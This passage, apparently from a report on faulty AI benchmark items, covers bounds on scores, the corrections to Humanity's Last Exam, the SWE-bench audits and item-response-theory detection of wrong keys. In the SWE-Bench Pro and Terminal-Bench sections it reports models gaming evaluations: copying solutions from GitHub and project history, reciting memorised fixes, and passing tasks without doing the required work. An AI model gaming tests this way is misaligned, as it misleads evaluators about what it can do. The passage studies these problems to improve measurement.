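If reviewers doubt 20 items but cannot establish the right answers, c is unknown. They can still calculate the lowest and highest scores A could deserve. Counting every disputed item as failed gives 64%, and counting every one as passed gives 84%, the same as credit-all. The interval is always r wide, here 20 points, however good the model is.

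Statisticians use the same calculation when some people in a survey do not answer. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) starts from the identity that the overall success rate equals the success rate among observed cases times their share, plus the success rate among missing cases times theirs. The data supply everything except the success rate among missing cases, which can be anything from 0 to 1. For A, the overall rate is therefore between 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.64 + 0.2 = 0.84. For a disputed item, we have the response but don't know whether it is correct. If an item has no correct answer, the bounds apply to how the model would have done on a sound version of it.

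In Manski's terms, voiding assumes that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. The data cannot refute this assumption, because the cases that could test it are missing. Stronger assumptions give more definite but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

An interval shows whether a model reaches a threshold only if the threshold lies outside it. A's interval runs from 64% to 84%, so it doesn't show whether A reaches 75%. With 20 disputed items out of 100, a model certainly passes if it gets at least 75 of the 80 sound items right, and certainly fails if it gets at most 54 right. Any number from 55 to 74 leaves the result undecided. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds of this kind for incomplete surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very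 conservative.

How useful the bounds are depends mainly on how many cases are in doubt. Guo looked at 1,892 ImageNet pictures that 66 classifiers had all got wrong, and found that 61% of those with a clear human annotation were mislabeled. The annotation was unclear for only 59. Counting all 59 as correctly labeled gives 60%, and counting them all as mislabeled gives 63%, so most of the pictures were mislabeled either way. In another sample, of 200 pictures from the ImageNet-A benchmark, an annotator could not decide about 60. The range was 7% to 37%, too wide to show whether ImageNet-A had a higher error rate than ImageNet's 11.1%.

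Partial knowledge can narrow the interval. Suppose reviewers are sure that all 20 keys are wrong but do not know the right answers. A's four matches must then be errors, so its interval narrows to 64% to 80%. B's 12 matches must be errors too, so its interval narrows to 60% to 68%. B therefore misses the 75% threshold whatever the right answers are, but A could still reach it.

The two models are harder to compare if the old keys might still be right. Subtracting B's highest possible score from A's lowest, and B's lowest from A's highest, shows that A's score minus B's could be anywhere from −16 to +24 points. Manski calls such limits "outer bounds" because they may be wider than necessary. These are wider than necessary if A and B gave the same answer to any of the disputed items, since identical answers are either both right or both wrong. But A matched four of the keys and B matched 12,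 so their answers differ on at least eight items. Even if they differ on only those eight, A's score minus B's could be anywhere from −4 to +12 points, so it is still unclear which model is better.

An audit of a sample may suggest how many items are faulty without identifying them all. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) derives bounds for this situation. If at most 20 of the 100 items are wrongly keyed, correcting them can lower or raise A's score of 68 by at most 20 marks, so its corrected score lies between 48% and 88%. Its accuracy on the sound items lies between 60%, if it was marked right on all 20 faulty items, and 85%, if it was marked wrong on all of them. Identifying the 20 items, even without correcting their keys, would halve the width of the first range, from 40 points to 20.

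The same reasoning gives a quick check on any published score. A is 7 points below the threshold, so as few as seven wrong keys could reverse that result. Once the possible flaw rate reaches 32%, all of A's failures could be due to flawed items, and the upper bound on its score is 100%.

Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, argue that when data may contain errors, estimating bounds is more natural than insisting on a single figure. That is good advice for reporting a result, but someone who has to act on it also needs a rule, preferably set in advance, for what to do when the decision threshold falls between the bounds.

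### What voiding costs

Even with perfect keys, a score is an estimate, because a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For a score p on n items marked right or wrong, the standard error is then √(p(1 − p)/n). It measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another.

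At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4.0 points with 100 items and 4.5 with 80. In general, voiding a share r of the items multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − r) if accuracy stays the same. However, voiding the faulty items lowers A's standard error from 4.7 points to 4.5, because it also raises A's score from 68% to 80%, and the standard error is smaller for scores further from 50%.

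Researchers usually calculate a 95% interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the score. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that in simulations with 100 items, such intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which works better for small tests. A's Wilson interval is about 58% to 76% if the benchmark keeps the faulty items and 70% to 87% if it voids them. The choice of rule moves A's score across the 75% threshold, but both intervals include 75%, so neither score is strong evidence of which side A's true accuracy is on.

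The reversal between A and B is no more reliable, since neither model's lead is large enough to rule out chance. Miller recommends comparing two models item by item because they tend to find the same items hard. Suppose A alone solves 12 of the 80 sound items, B alone solves eight, and they have the same result on the other 60. A then leads by 5 points, with a standard error of 5.6, compared with 6.6 if the scores were treated as independent. In the original scoring, B's lead of 4 points would have a standard error of at least 5.3.

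A larger benchmark would reduce these errors, but it would not narrow the worst-case bounds if the flaw rate stayed the same. If 200 of 1,000 items were disputed, the bounds would still be 20 points apart.

Voiding can also change what a test measures. Suppose 50 of the 100 items are on biology and 50 on chemistry, and all 20 faulty items are on chemistry. Voiding them leaves 50 biology items and 30 chemistry items. If A got 48 of the biology items right (96%) and 16 of the remaining chemistry items (53%), its voided score is still 64 out of 80, or 80%. But if the two subjects are weighted equally again, as in the original test, its score is the average of 96% and 53%, just under 75%, and A misses the threshold.

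This reweighting is one of the methods Manski sets out for missing data. It assumes only that the voided chemistry items resemble the other chemistry items, which is more plausible than assuming they resemble the whole test. It will not help if the faulty items are unusual within their subject, or if a subject has hardly any sound items left.

Relabeling and removing items can also shift the balance of correct answers. *RePOPE* (2025) fixes wrong labels and removes ambiguous questions in a benchmark that asks whether a given object appears in a picture. These changes left unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and the paper warns that this may bias accuracy. For example, a model inclined to say "yes" scores higher when a larger share of the correct answers are "yes".

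Difficulty is the hardest part of the mix to control because faulty items often differ from the rest. In the word-sense test, GPT-5.5 got 95.6% of all 4,861 items right, but only 66.1% of the 307 that experts had reviewed and kept. Voiding those 307 would have raised its score by two points, to about 97.6%, just by removing hard items.

On Humanity's Last Exam, voiding would have had the opposite effect. Zhai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 14.4% on the faulty questions in their original form and 52.5% after revision, while its score on the whole exam rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. These figures imply that the revised questions made up about 26% of the exam and GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the rest. Voiding the faulty questions would therefore have given it about 40%, three points less than revising them did. This comparison is rough because the rest of the exam includes questions that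 the reviewers could neither confirm nor fix, which may have lowered GPT-5.2's score on that part.

Keeping only items that pass a strict check can change the difficulty even more. Guo tested 36 other models on 5,735 ImageNet pictures that most of the 66 classifiers had got wrong. The models' accuracy was 22%, and about half of their errors were on mislabeled pictures. Two separate relabeling projects agreed that 444 of the pictures showed only the labeled object, and accuracy on those was 44%. That selection removed wrong labels, but it also removed correctly labeled scenes with several objects, so wrong labels alone may not explain the whole difference.

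## What happened when AI benchmarks were corrected?

Unlike exam boards, people who correct an AI benchmark can retest the models whenever they like. They can therefore use almost any remedy, and they have tried most of them. They have also disagreed about how many items were faulty, even when reviewing the same questions.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used a statistical filter to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had crowd workers check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had experts check MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which most developers then reported scores for every new model. The experts re-examined 100 questions in each subject, 5,700 in all, and the corrected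 set became MMLU-Redux. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, but the errors were very unevenly spread. In virology, 57% of the questions analysed had one.

Correcting so few questions barely changes the total score. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on samples of both versions, and average accuracy was 79% on MMLU and 81% on MMLU-Redux. The errors would have been a much bigger problem for anyone who used the virology questions alone to judge what a model knew about viruses.

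### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to build a much harder test in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They invited experts to submit questions and accepted only those that the then-leading models got wrong. Reviewers then rated the submissions, but did not have to fully verify an author's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

Keeping only the questions that models fail tends to let wrong keys through. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The models are marked wrong on practically all of the 50, since even a correct answer does not match the key. They also fail 190 of the sound questions. The share of questions with a wrong key therefore rises from 5% of those submitted to about 21% of those kept (50 out of 240).

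In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used experts and its own agents to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points). One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer is oganesson, an element of which physicists have only ever made five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and is missing from published figures for the gases found on Earth. FutureHouse voided the questions that failed its checks. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that it released a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, containing only the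 questions that passed.

The exam's organisers responded with their own review, which produced a lower figure. Experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of a biology, chemistry and health subset, and on 15.4% of questions across the exam. Much of the gap comes from the counting rule. Phan and colleagues calculate that if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, the 18% rises to 25%, just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3% to 32.7%. The two reviews also covered slightly different questions, and FutureHouse looked for conflicts with the literature, while the organisers asked experts whether they agreed with the key.

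Requiring more than one dissenter protects a sound question from one careless reviewer. The rule is less clearly right when only a handful of specialists can check an answer, because the lone dissenter may be the one who knows the literature. Physicians do often disagree about complex health topics, as the organisers point out, but an item is ill-posed if experts disagree in good faith and the key accepts only one side. The organisers had already run a bug bounty before FutureHouse's audit, inviting the public to report errors, and they also started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep updating.

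Zhai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to correct the exam's faulty questions instead of removing them. Outside specialists judged each item's question, answer and worked solution separately. AI models attempted every question eight times as a cross-check, and in-house experts made the decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that looked fixable, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are the uncertain ones.

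Judging by the change in scores, roughly a quarter of the questions had a fault that could make a model lose a mark. The 73% figure overstates how much of the exam is faulty, because some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders never see, and many of the uncertain questions may be sound.

Some of the new keys are open to argument too. One question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. It asks what share of the proposals will be accepted if the same model does both. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they do a calculation. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the theory. The old key describes what can happen on real machines, so the case for relabeling depends on whether a reader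 would take the question to be about theory or practice.

The corrections had a large effect on scores. Each figure below is an average over five attempts, and the last two columns cover only text questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, HLE-Verified | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
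| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues report typical gains of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on the questions with a faulty statement or answer. No model overtook another on the whole exam because the faults had lowered all their scores by similar amounts. Some gaps between models did change, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. Alibaba was revising a test on which its own Qwen model competes, but that model gained only eight or nine points, much like the others.

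The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions. On the original questions, the model had often been confident in correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

Some subjects benefited more than others. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle most disputes. Among the questions that failed the first check, the reviewers found more than a third of the mathematics and biology answers wrong, but marked between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. An exam with only the certified questions would therefore have a smaller share of engineering and humanities questions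 than the original.

Expert time is the main constraint on this kind of work, especially in medicine. *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a way to correct MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate clinical risk scores from patients' notes, with less physician time. An AI model had extracted the data behind the original answers, so the answer key included some of its mistakes. For the revision, AI checkers reviewed the items first and passed the most contentious ones to physicians. A model trained on the corrected answers was more accurate than the same model trained on the originals.

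### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI gave up

SWE-bench Verified was itself a correction of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that took real bug reports from 12 Python projects and used the developers' own tests to check a model's fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 that seemed free of serious faults. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

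OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had material faults. In 49 of them, the tests required specific implementation details. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

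The task with the unmentioned "get_annotation" function, pylint-4551, belongs to the first group. A user had complained that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. If a variable "a" was marked as text, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". A model's fix may produce that diagram and still fail, because Python stops at the line that imports "get_annotation" and runs none of the tests in the file.

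The second group includes sympy-18199, the task whose description covers one bug out of three. It concerns a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), where a solution is a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The described bug is that the function leaves out x = 0, which is a solution whenever p divides a exactly. In the bug report's example, a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. Both 0⁵ and 17 × 17 leave no remainder when divided by 17, so the function should list 0. The fix is small, but the hidden tests cover the developers' whole change, which also extended the function to values of p that are not prime. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

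Both tasks look fixable. An auditor could relabel the sympy task by deleting the tests unrelated to its description and rescoring the saved solutions. The pylint description could name the required function, though the models would then have to try the task again. OpenAI instead stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to stop too, which in effect voids all 500 items.

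Besides the faulty tests, OpenAI's other reason was that it found signs that models had seen the tasks and their solutions, which are public, in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for details they could only have remembered. All three could reproduce at least some of the original fixes or descriptions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of the description and the exact code change.

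Memorisation and strict tests distort scores more together than either does alone, because a strict test penalises models that work out their own solution but not models that remember the developers' solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not clearly ask for. The model recalled in its written reasoning that this parameter was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

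OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because they were hard to solve, so their 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but the true share may be higher because low-coverage tests are more likely among the tasks that models usually pass. A model that scored 80.9% and failed all 82 faulty tasks would have solved about 97% of the rest, leaving very little room to measure further progress.

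In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built on the same principle. According to Scale AI, the data company that created it, human experts added context and requirements to vague task descriptions before any model was tested on it, instead of discarding those tasks.

Later in 2026 OpenAI also audited this benchmark. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI investigators examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a library catalogue project. The description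 specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instruction fails.

The engineers and the AI investigators overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the investigators in 4.1%. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both counts could be too low. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation, this time without naming a replacement.

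An estimate that 30% of the tasks are broken suggests that models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with that score fails 19.7% of the tasks, or 144, so even if every failure was on a broken task, the broken tasks it passed would make up at least 10.3% of the benchmark. It passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the AI investigators considered broken, and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers considered broken.

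Low-coverage tests can explain only part of this. The engineers' 9.4% is about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault should have made them harder to pass, or at least 26 by the investigators' figures. The model may have guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have memorized the solution.

The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026. Some models had copied the right solution from the project's stored history of changes. After the firm substituted another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. The new benchmark has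 different tasks, so the change in ranking cannot be attributed to faulty items alone.

Readers can't calculate the best model's score on the sound tasks from the published figures. A model that scored 80.3% overall could have solved anywhere from 73% to 100% of the 531 sound tasks, depending on how many of the 200 broken ones it passed. OpenAI had the models' attempts but did not report a score for the smaller set. Dan and colleagues chose to continue the benchmark in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

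### Does rewriting remove more faults than it adds?

Experts clarified the task descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro, but about 30% of the tasks still turned out to be broken, so repairing a benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee that its items are sound. Balepur and colleagues tested how well AI models repair flawed questions. Their toolkit uses AI judges to check each question against 19 rules that educators use for writing multiple-choice items. For example, a question should have one right answer, the wrong options should be plausible, and the right one should not stand out by its length. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, told three models which rules each question broke, and asked them for a corrected version.

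Before the rewriting, 97% of the questions broke at least two rules. Afterwards, 64% to 68% still did, depending on the model. Only 26% to 32% had no faults, and 56% to 68% had a new fault.

Mistakes by the AI judges may account for much of the last figure. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, object that AI judges assessed the repairs and no expert confirmed the result. Suppose a judge wrongly finds fault with 5% of perfect questions under each of the 19 rules, and its mistakes are independent. It will then report at least one fault in 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, of perfect questions. The best judge overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human annotators on only 82% of decisions about AI benchmarks, and a judge that never reported a fault would have agreed on 74%.

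The rules also differ greatly in importance, since a second correct option can make many more models lose a mark than a clumsy sentence does. Some published revisions have introduced the more serious kind of fault. MMLU-Pro added AI-written options, meant to be wrong, to make MMLU harder, and this lowered average accuracy from 79% to 63%. But Balepur and colleagues found that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key says "zero", but one of the added options is "does not change", which is also correct, so models that choose it wrongly lose a mark.

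GoldenSwag revised HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, by removing items that looked faulty. According to AI judges, the share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between the question and the options rose from 68% to 79%. If the judges are right about both, the revision improved the benchmark overall, since a second correct answer damages a score far more than bad grammar does.

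Rewriting can also remove a question's flaws but change what it tests. Moore and Diana describe a trial in which an AI system revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revisions free of writing faults, but only 14 still tested the intended content. In another trial, ten outside evaluators saw no significant overall difference between 36 health questions and their revised versions, whereas four of the study's authors preferred the revisions. This was not necessarily bias, since the authors had agreed beforehand on how to apply the criteria, but the difference is a reason not to let the people who repair an item be the only ones to approve it.

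These results are evidence against letting a model rewrite questions unsupervised. They are much weaker evidence about the procedure Dan and colleagues used, in which an engineer who had not seen the original had to solve each repaired task, or about the two independent teams that worked on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Does removal leave a fair test?

Removing faulty items avoids the risk of rewriting them badly, but it can change a ranking. Balepur and colleagues ran ten models on questions from 12 benchmarks, then left out every question that broke at least two of the 19 rules. To see how much of the effect came from having fewer questions, they also removed the same number at random, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The table gives the six highest-scoring models, with their ranks in brackets.

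| Model | All questions | Random removal | Flawed questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 91.6% (1) | 95.8% (2) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2) | 90.8% (3) | 93.7% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 90.9% (2) | 96.1% (1) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 89.9% (4) | 95.3% (3) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% (5) | 87.2% (5) | 91.9% (6) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6) | 86.8% (6) | 92.7% (5) |

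Removing the flawed questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. This changed the ranking more than removing questions at random did. Removing questions that were available online, or that models could answer from the options alone, did not change the ranking.

In the middle column, all six models gained about four points, even though removing questions at random should not raise scores. This is probably because the number of questions removed varied by benchmark. Every question sampled from HellaSwag broke at least two rules, so that benchmark was removed entirely, while benchmarks based on student exams kept far more of their questions. If this explanation is right, nearly half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 9.6-point gain came from the changed mix of benchmarks, and the rest came from which questions remained within each benchmark.

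Even that remainder may not be due to the flaws. Moore and Diana note that the filtered questions may differ from the others in content and difficulty, and that removing an equal number at random does not control for this. For instance, long, complicated questions probably break more writing rules than short factual ones, and some models may be relatively better at short ones. They would prefer to repair each faulty question, keep the same topic coverage and rerun all the models. The revision of Humanity's Last Exam comes close to this design, and it did not change the models' ranking on the whole exam.

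The filter was also broad. Balepur and colleagues estimate that in seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions break two or more rules. Educators consider such questions unacceptable in a student exam, but most of them still have a defensible answer and a correct key. Leaving out nine-tenths of a benchmark because of how the questions are written is a much larger intervention than leaving out 6% of MMLU because the answers are wrong.

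### Errata and replacements

Readers of a benchmark score need to know which version of the benchmark it comes from and what faults the benchmark's makers have found. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would contain any audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset. For SWE-Bench Pro, this second score would replace the range of 73% to 100% with a single number.

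Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, keeps a log of benchmark changes in its *SWE-bench Verified*. On 12 February 2026, the group upgraded the environments, the limits on how much text a model may produce, and the software through which models work on the tasks. It named the result version 2.0.0 and reran key models. Two smaller changes the next day became versions 2.0.1 and 2.0.2, each with a note that Epoch AI did not expect scores to change. Readers can therefore see which scores are comparable, although these entries concern the test setup, not faults in the tasks themselves.

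A newer benchmark, ProgramBench, has a rival version but no list of corrections. Meta released it in May 2026. It gives a model a program that it can run but not read and asks it to write a new one that behaves the same way. An agent wrote the tests for its 200 tasks. The company Vetto has since published *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks on the same premise, with extra controls against duplicated tests, poor environments, cheating and unfairness. The new set may well be fairer and more reliable, as Vetto claims, but it does not identify which of the original 200 tasks are faulty, so it cannot correct the scores that models have already received on them.

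## Does the search for faulty items skew the result?

Reviewers often start with the items that models failed, because a strong model's failure is a hint that the item may be faulty. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 programming tasks. Reviewers examine the 30 failures, find that strict tests rejected 15 correct solutions, and count those as passes. The score rises to 85%. They then examine the 70 original passes and find 10 incomplete solutions that low-coverage tests let through, so the score falls to 75%.

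Stopping after the failures would have made the score less accurate, moving it from 5 points too low (70%) to 10 points too high (85%). However careful the reviewers are, checking failures alone can only raise a score, because they will find strict tests but miss low-coverage tests, which show up among the passes.

A one-sided review can also give two equally good models different scores. Suppose a second model also passes 70 tasks and fails 15 others only because the tests are too strict, but the first model failed only five of those 15. If reviewers loosen tests only where the first model failed, the first model rises to 85% and the second to 75%.

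### Undeserved passes

When OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed, the two main faults it named both reject correct work. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined solutions that had passed the same benchmark. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original bug, so Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests on solutions by three AI coding tools. On average, 7.8% of the passing solutions failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points.

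They also had an AI model write new tests to compare the passing solutions with the developers' own, and 29.6% of the passing solutions differed. Since a solution can differ from the original and still be right, they inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. Overall, they estimate that about 11% of the passes were undeserved and that scores were about six points too high.

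*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, applied a stricter standard by asking the software projects' maintainers whether they would accept solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The share that were wrong may be smaller, since maintainers can reject working code for its quality. The models also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would.

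Some passes are undeserved because the model found the answer instead of working it out. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and that it passed only 237 of them again after losing access to the site. They also cite another team's revision of the benchmark. After that team blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. This revision lowered the model's score considerably, whereas corrections to Humanity's Last Exam raised every model's score.

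Auditing only the passes has the opposite bias, because it can only lower scores. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges read 3,810 passing runs for signs that the model had not really done the task. This is a sensible way to look for cheating.

Reviewers can avoid both biases by examining the items without looking at any results. Dan and colleagues did this and also audited failures. In the failure audit, an AI judge looked for reasonable solutions that the tests had rejected, and it flagged 54 tasks. In the other audit, an AI agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and original solution, and a human checked the flags. This audit flagged 161 tasks, 146 of which the failure audit had not flagged. The faults the agent looked for included required behaviour that no test checks, which failed runs cannot expose.

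In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor used a similar approach on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task's test coverage from 1 to 5 and gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The blogger judged two of these to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to assess another three. In one task, the model must recover lost changes to a website and merge them, but the tests check only the final files. Copies of those files were in a folder the model could open, so it could pass without merging anything.

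### How item statistics flag suspects

Reading every item takes a long time, so researchers use models' results to decide which to read first. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, then calculate the point-biserial correlation between each item and the total score, as examiners do for exam questions. Here is an example with three invented items and six models.

| Model's total score | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
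|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | pass | fail | pass |
| 80% | pass | fail | fail |
| 70% | pass | fail | fail |
| 60% | fail | pass | fail |
| 50% | fail | pass | pass |
| 40% | fail | pass | pass |
| Correlation with total score | +0.88 | −0.88 | −0.29 |

Item X behaves like a sound item. Item Y appears to have a wrong key, because the strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong. Truong and colleagues found a real item on which misunderstanding the question helped. The item, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, asks in slang for a story about a scheming "bird tech entrepreneur". Models that didn't realise "bird" meant a woman, and wrote about actual birds, scored better.

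Truong and colleagues chose items for review by correlating each item with all the others instead of with the total score. They used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats a pass or fail as showing whether an underlying continuous quantity reached a cut-off. An item is suspect if its average correlation with the other items is low or negative.

Item response theory explains why these correlations should be positive. It models the chance of passing an item from the candidate's ability and the item's difficulty. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a candidate of ability θ passes an item of difficulty z with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z)). The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is 2 units higher and 12% when it is 2 units lower. Truong and colleagues prove that the Rasch model must hold if the total score contains all the information about ability in the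 results. Under this model, a candidate with higher ability is more likely to pass every item, so candidates who pass one item should be more likely to pass any other.

They applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models for each. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, they found 16 faulty items that an earlier revision had missed. One question gives prices in dollars and cents, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Such errors can greatly affect rankings when most models score close to 100%. In the earlier revision of GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

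Truong and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1 model as a first reviewer on 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 of which were faulty, nearly all because of the grader. For each question, o1 received the answer key and several models' responses, labeled the item valid or invalid, and gave a reason for an expert to check. Of the items it flagged as invalid, 98% were faulty.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more flexible curve on the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks:

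P(match the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply success changes with ability. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d. If the key is right, d should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel began with 20,986 items and set aside 1,822, mostly ones on which every model gave the same answer. To keep suspicious items from distorting the ability scale, they estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which models that were more accurate on similar items tended to succeed. They then fitted two curves to each of the 19,164 remaining items, one that rises with ability (d fixed at 1) and one that falls (d fixed at 0). The falling curve fitted better for 874 items, meaning that stronger models were less likely to give the keyed answer. Land and Bikel ranked these items by how much better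 the falling curve fitted.

Of the top 200 items, 95% had a wrong key. In one, models had to choose the better of two answers about business etiquette in Japan, and the key favoured an answer claiming that women are expected to lead meetings. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed them is much simpler and reached 91.5%, so the elaborate model added only a little. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes a method that assumes no particular curve, only that success on one item should rise with success on another. It records the direction of the relationship so that wrong keys stand out.

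The flagged items can also reveal memorisation. On the benchmarks that compare responses, one model used to score responses during training matched 78% of the suspect answer keys, while similar models matched 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that the first model may have trained on overlapping data, but they could not check this.

### What the flags miss

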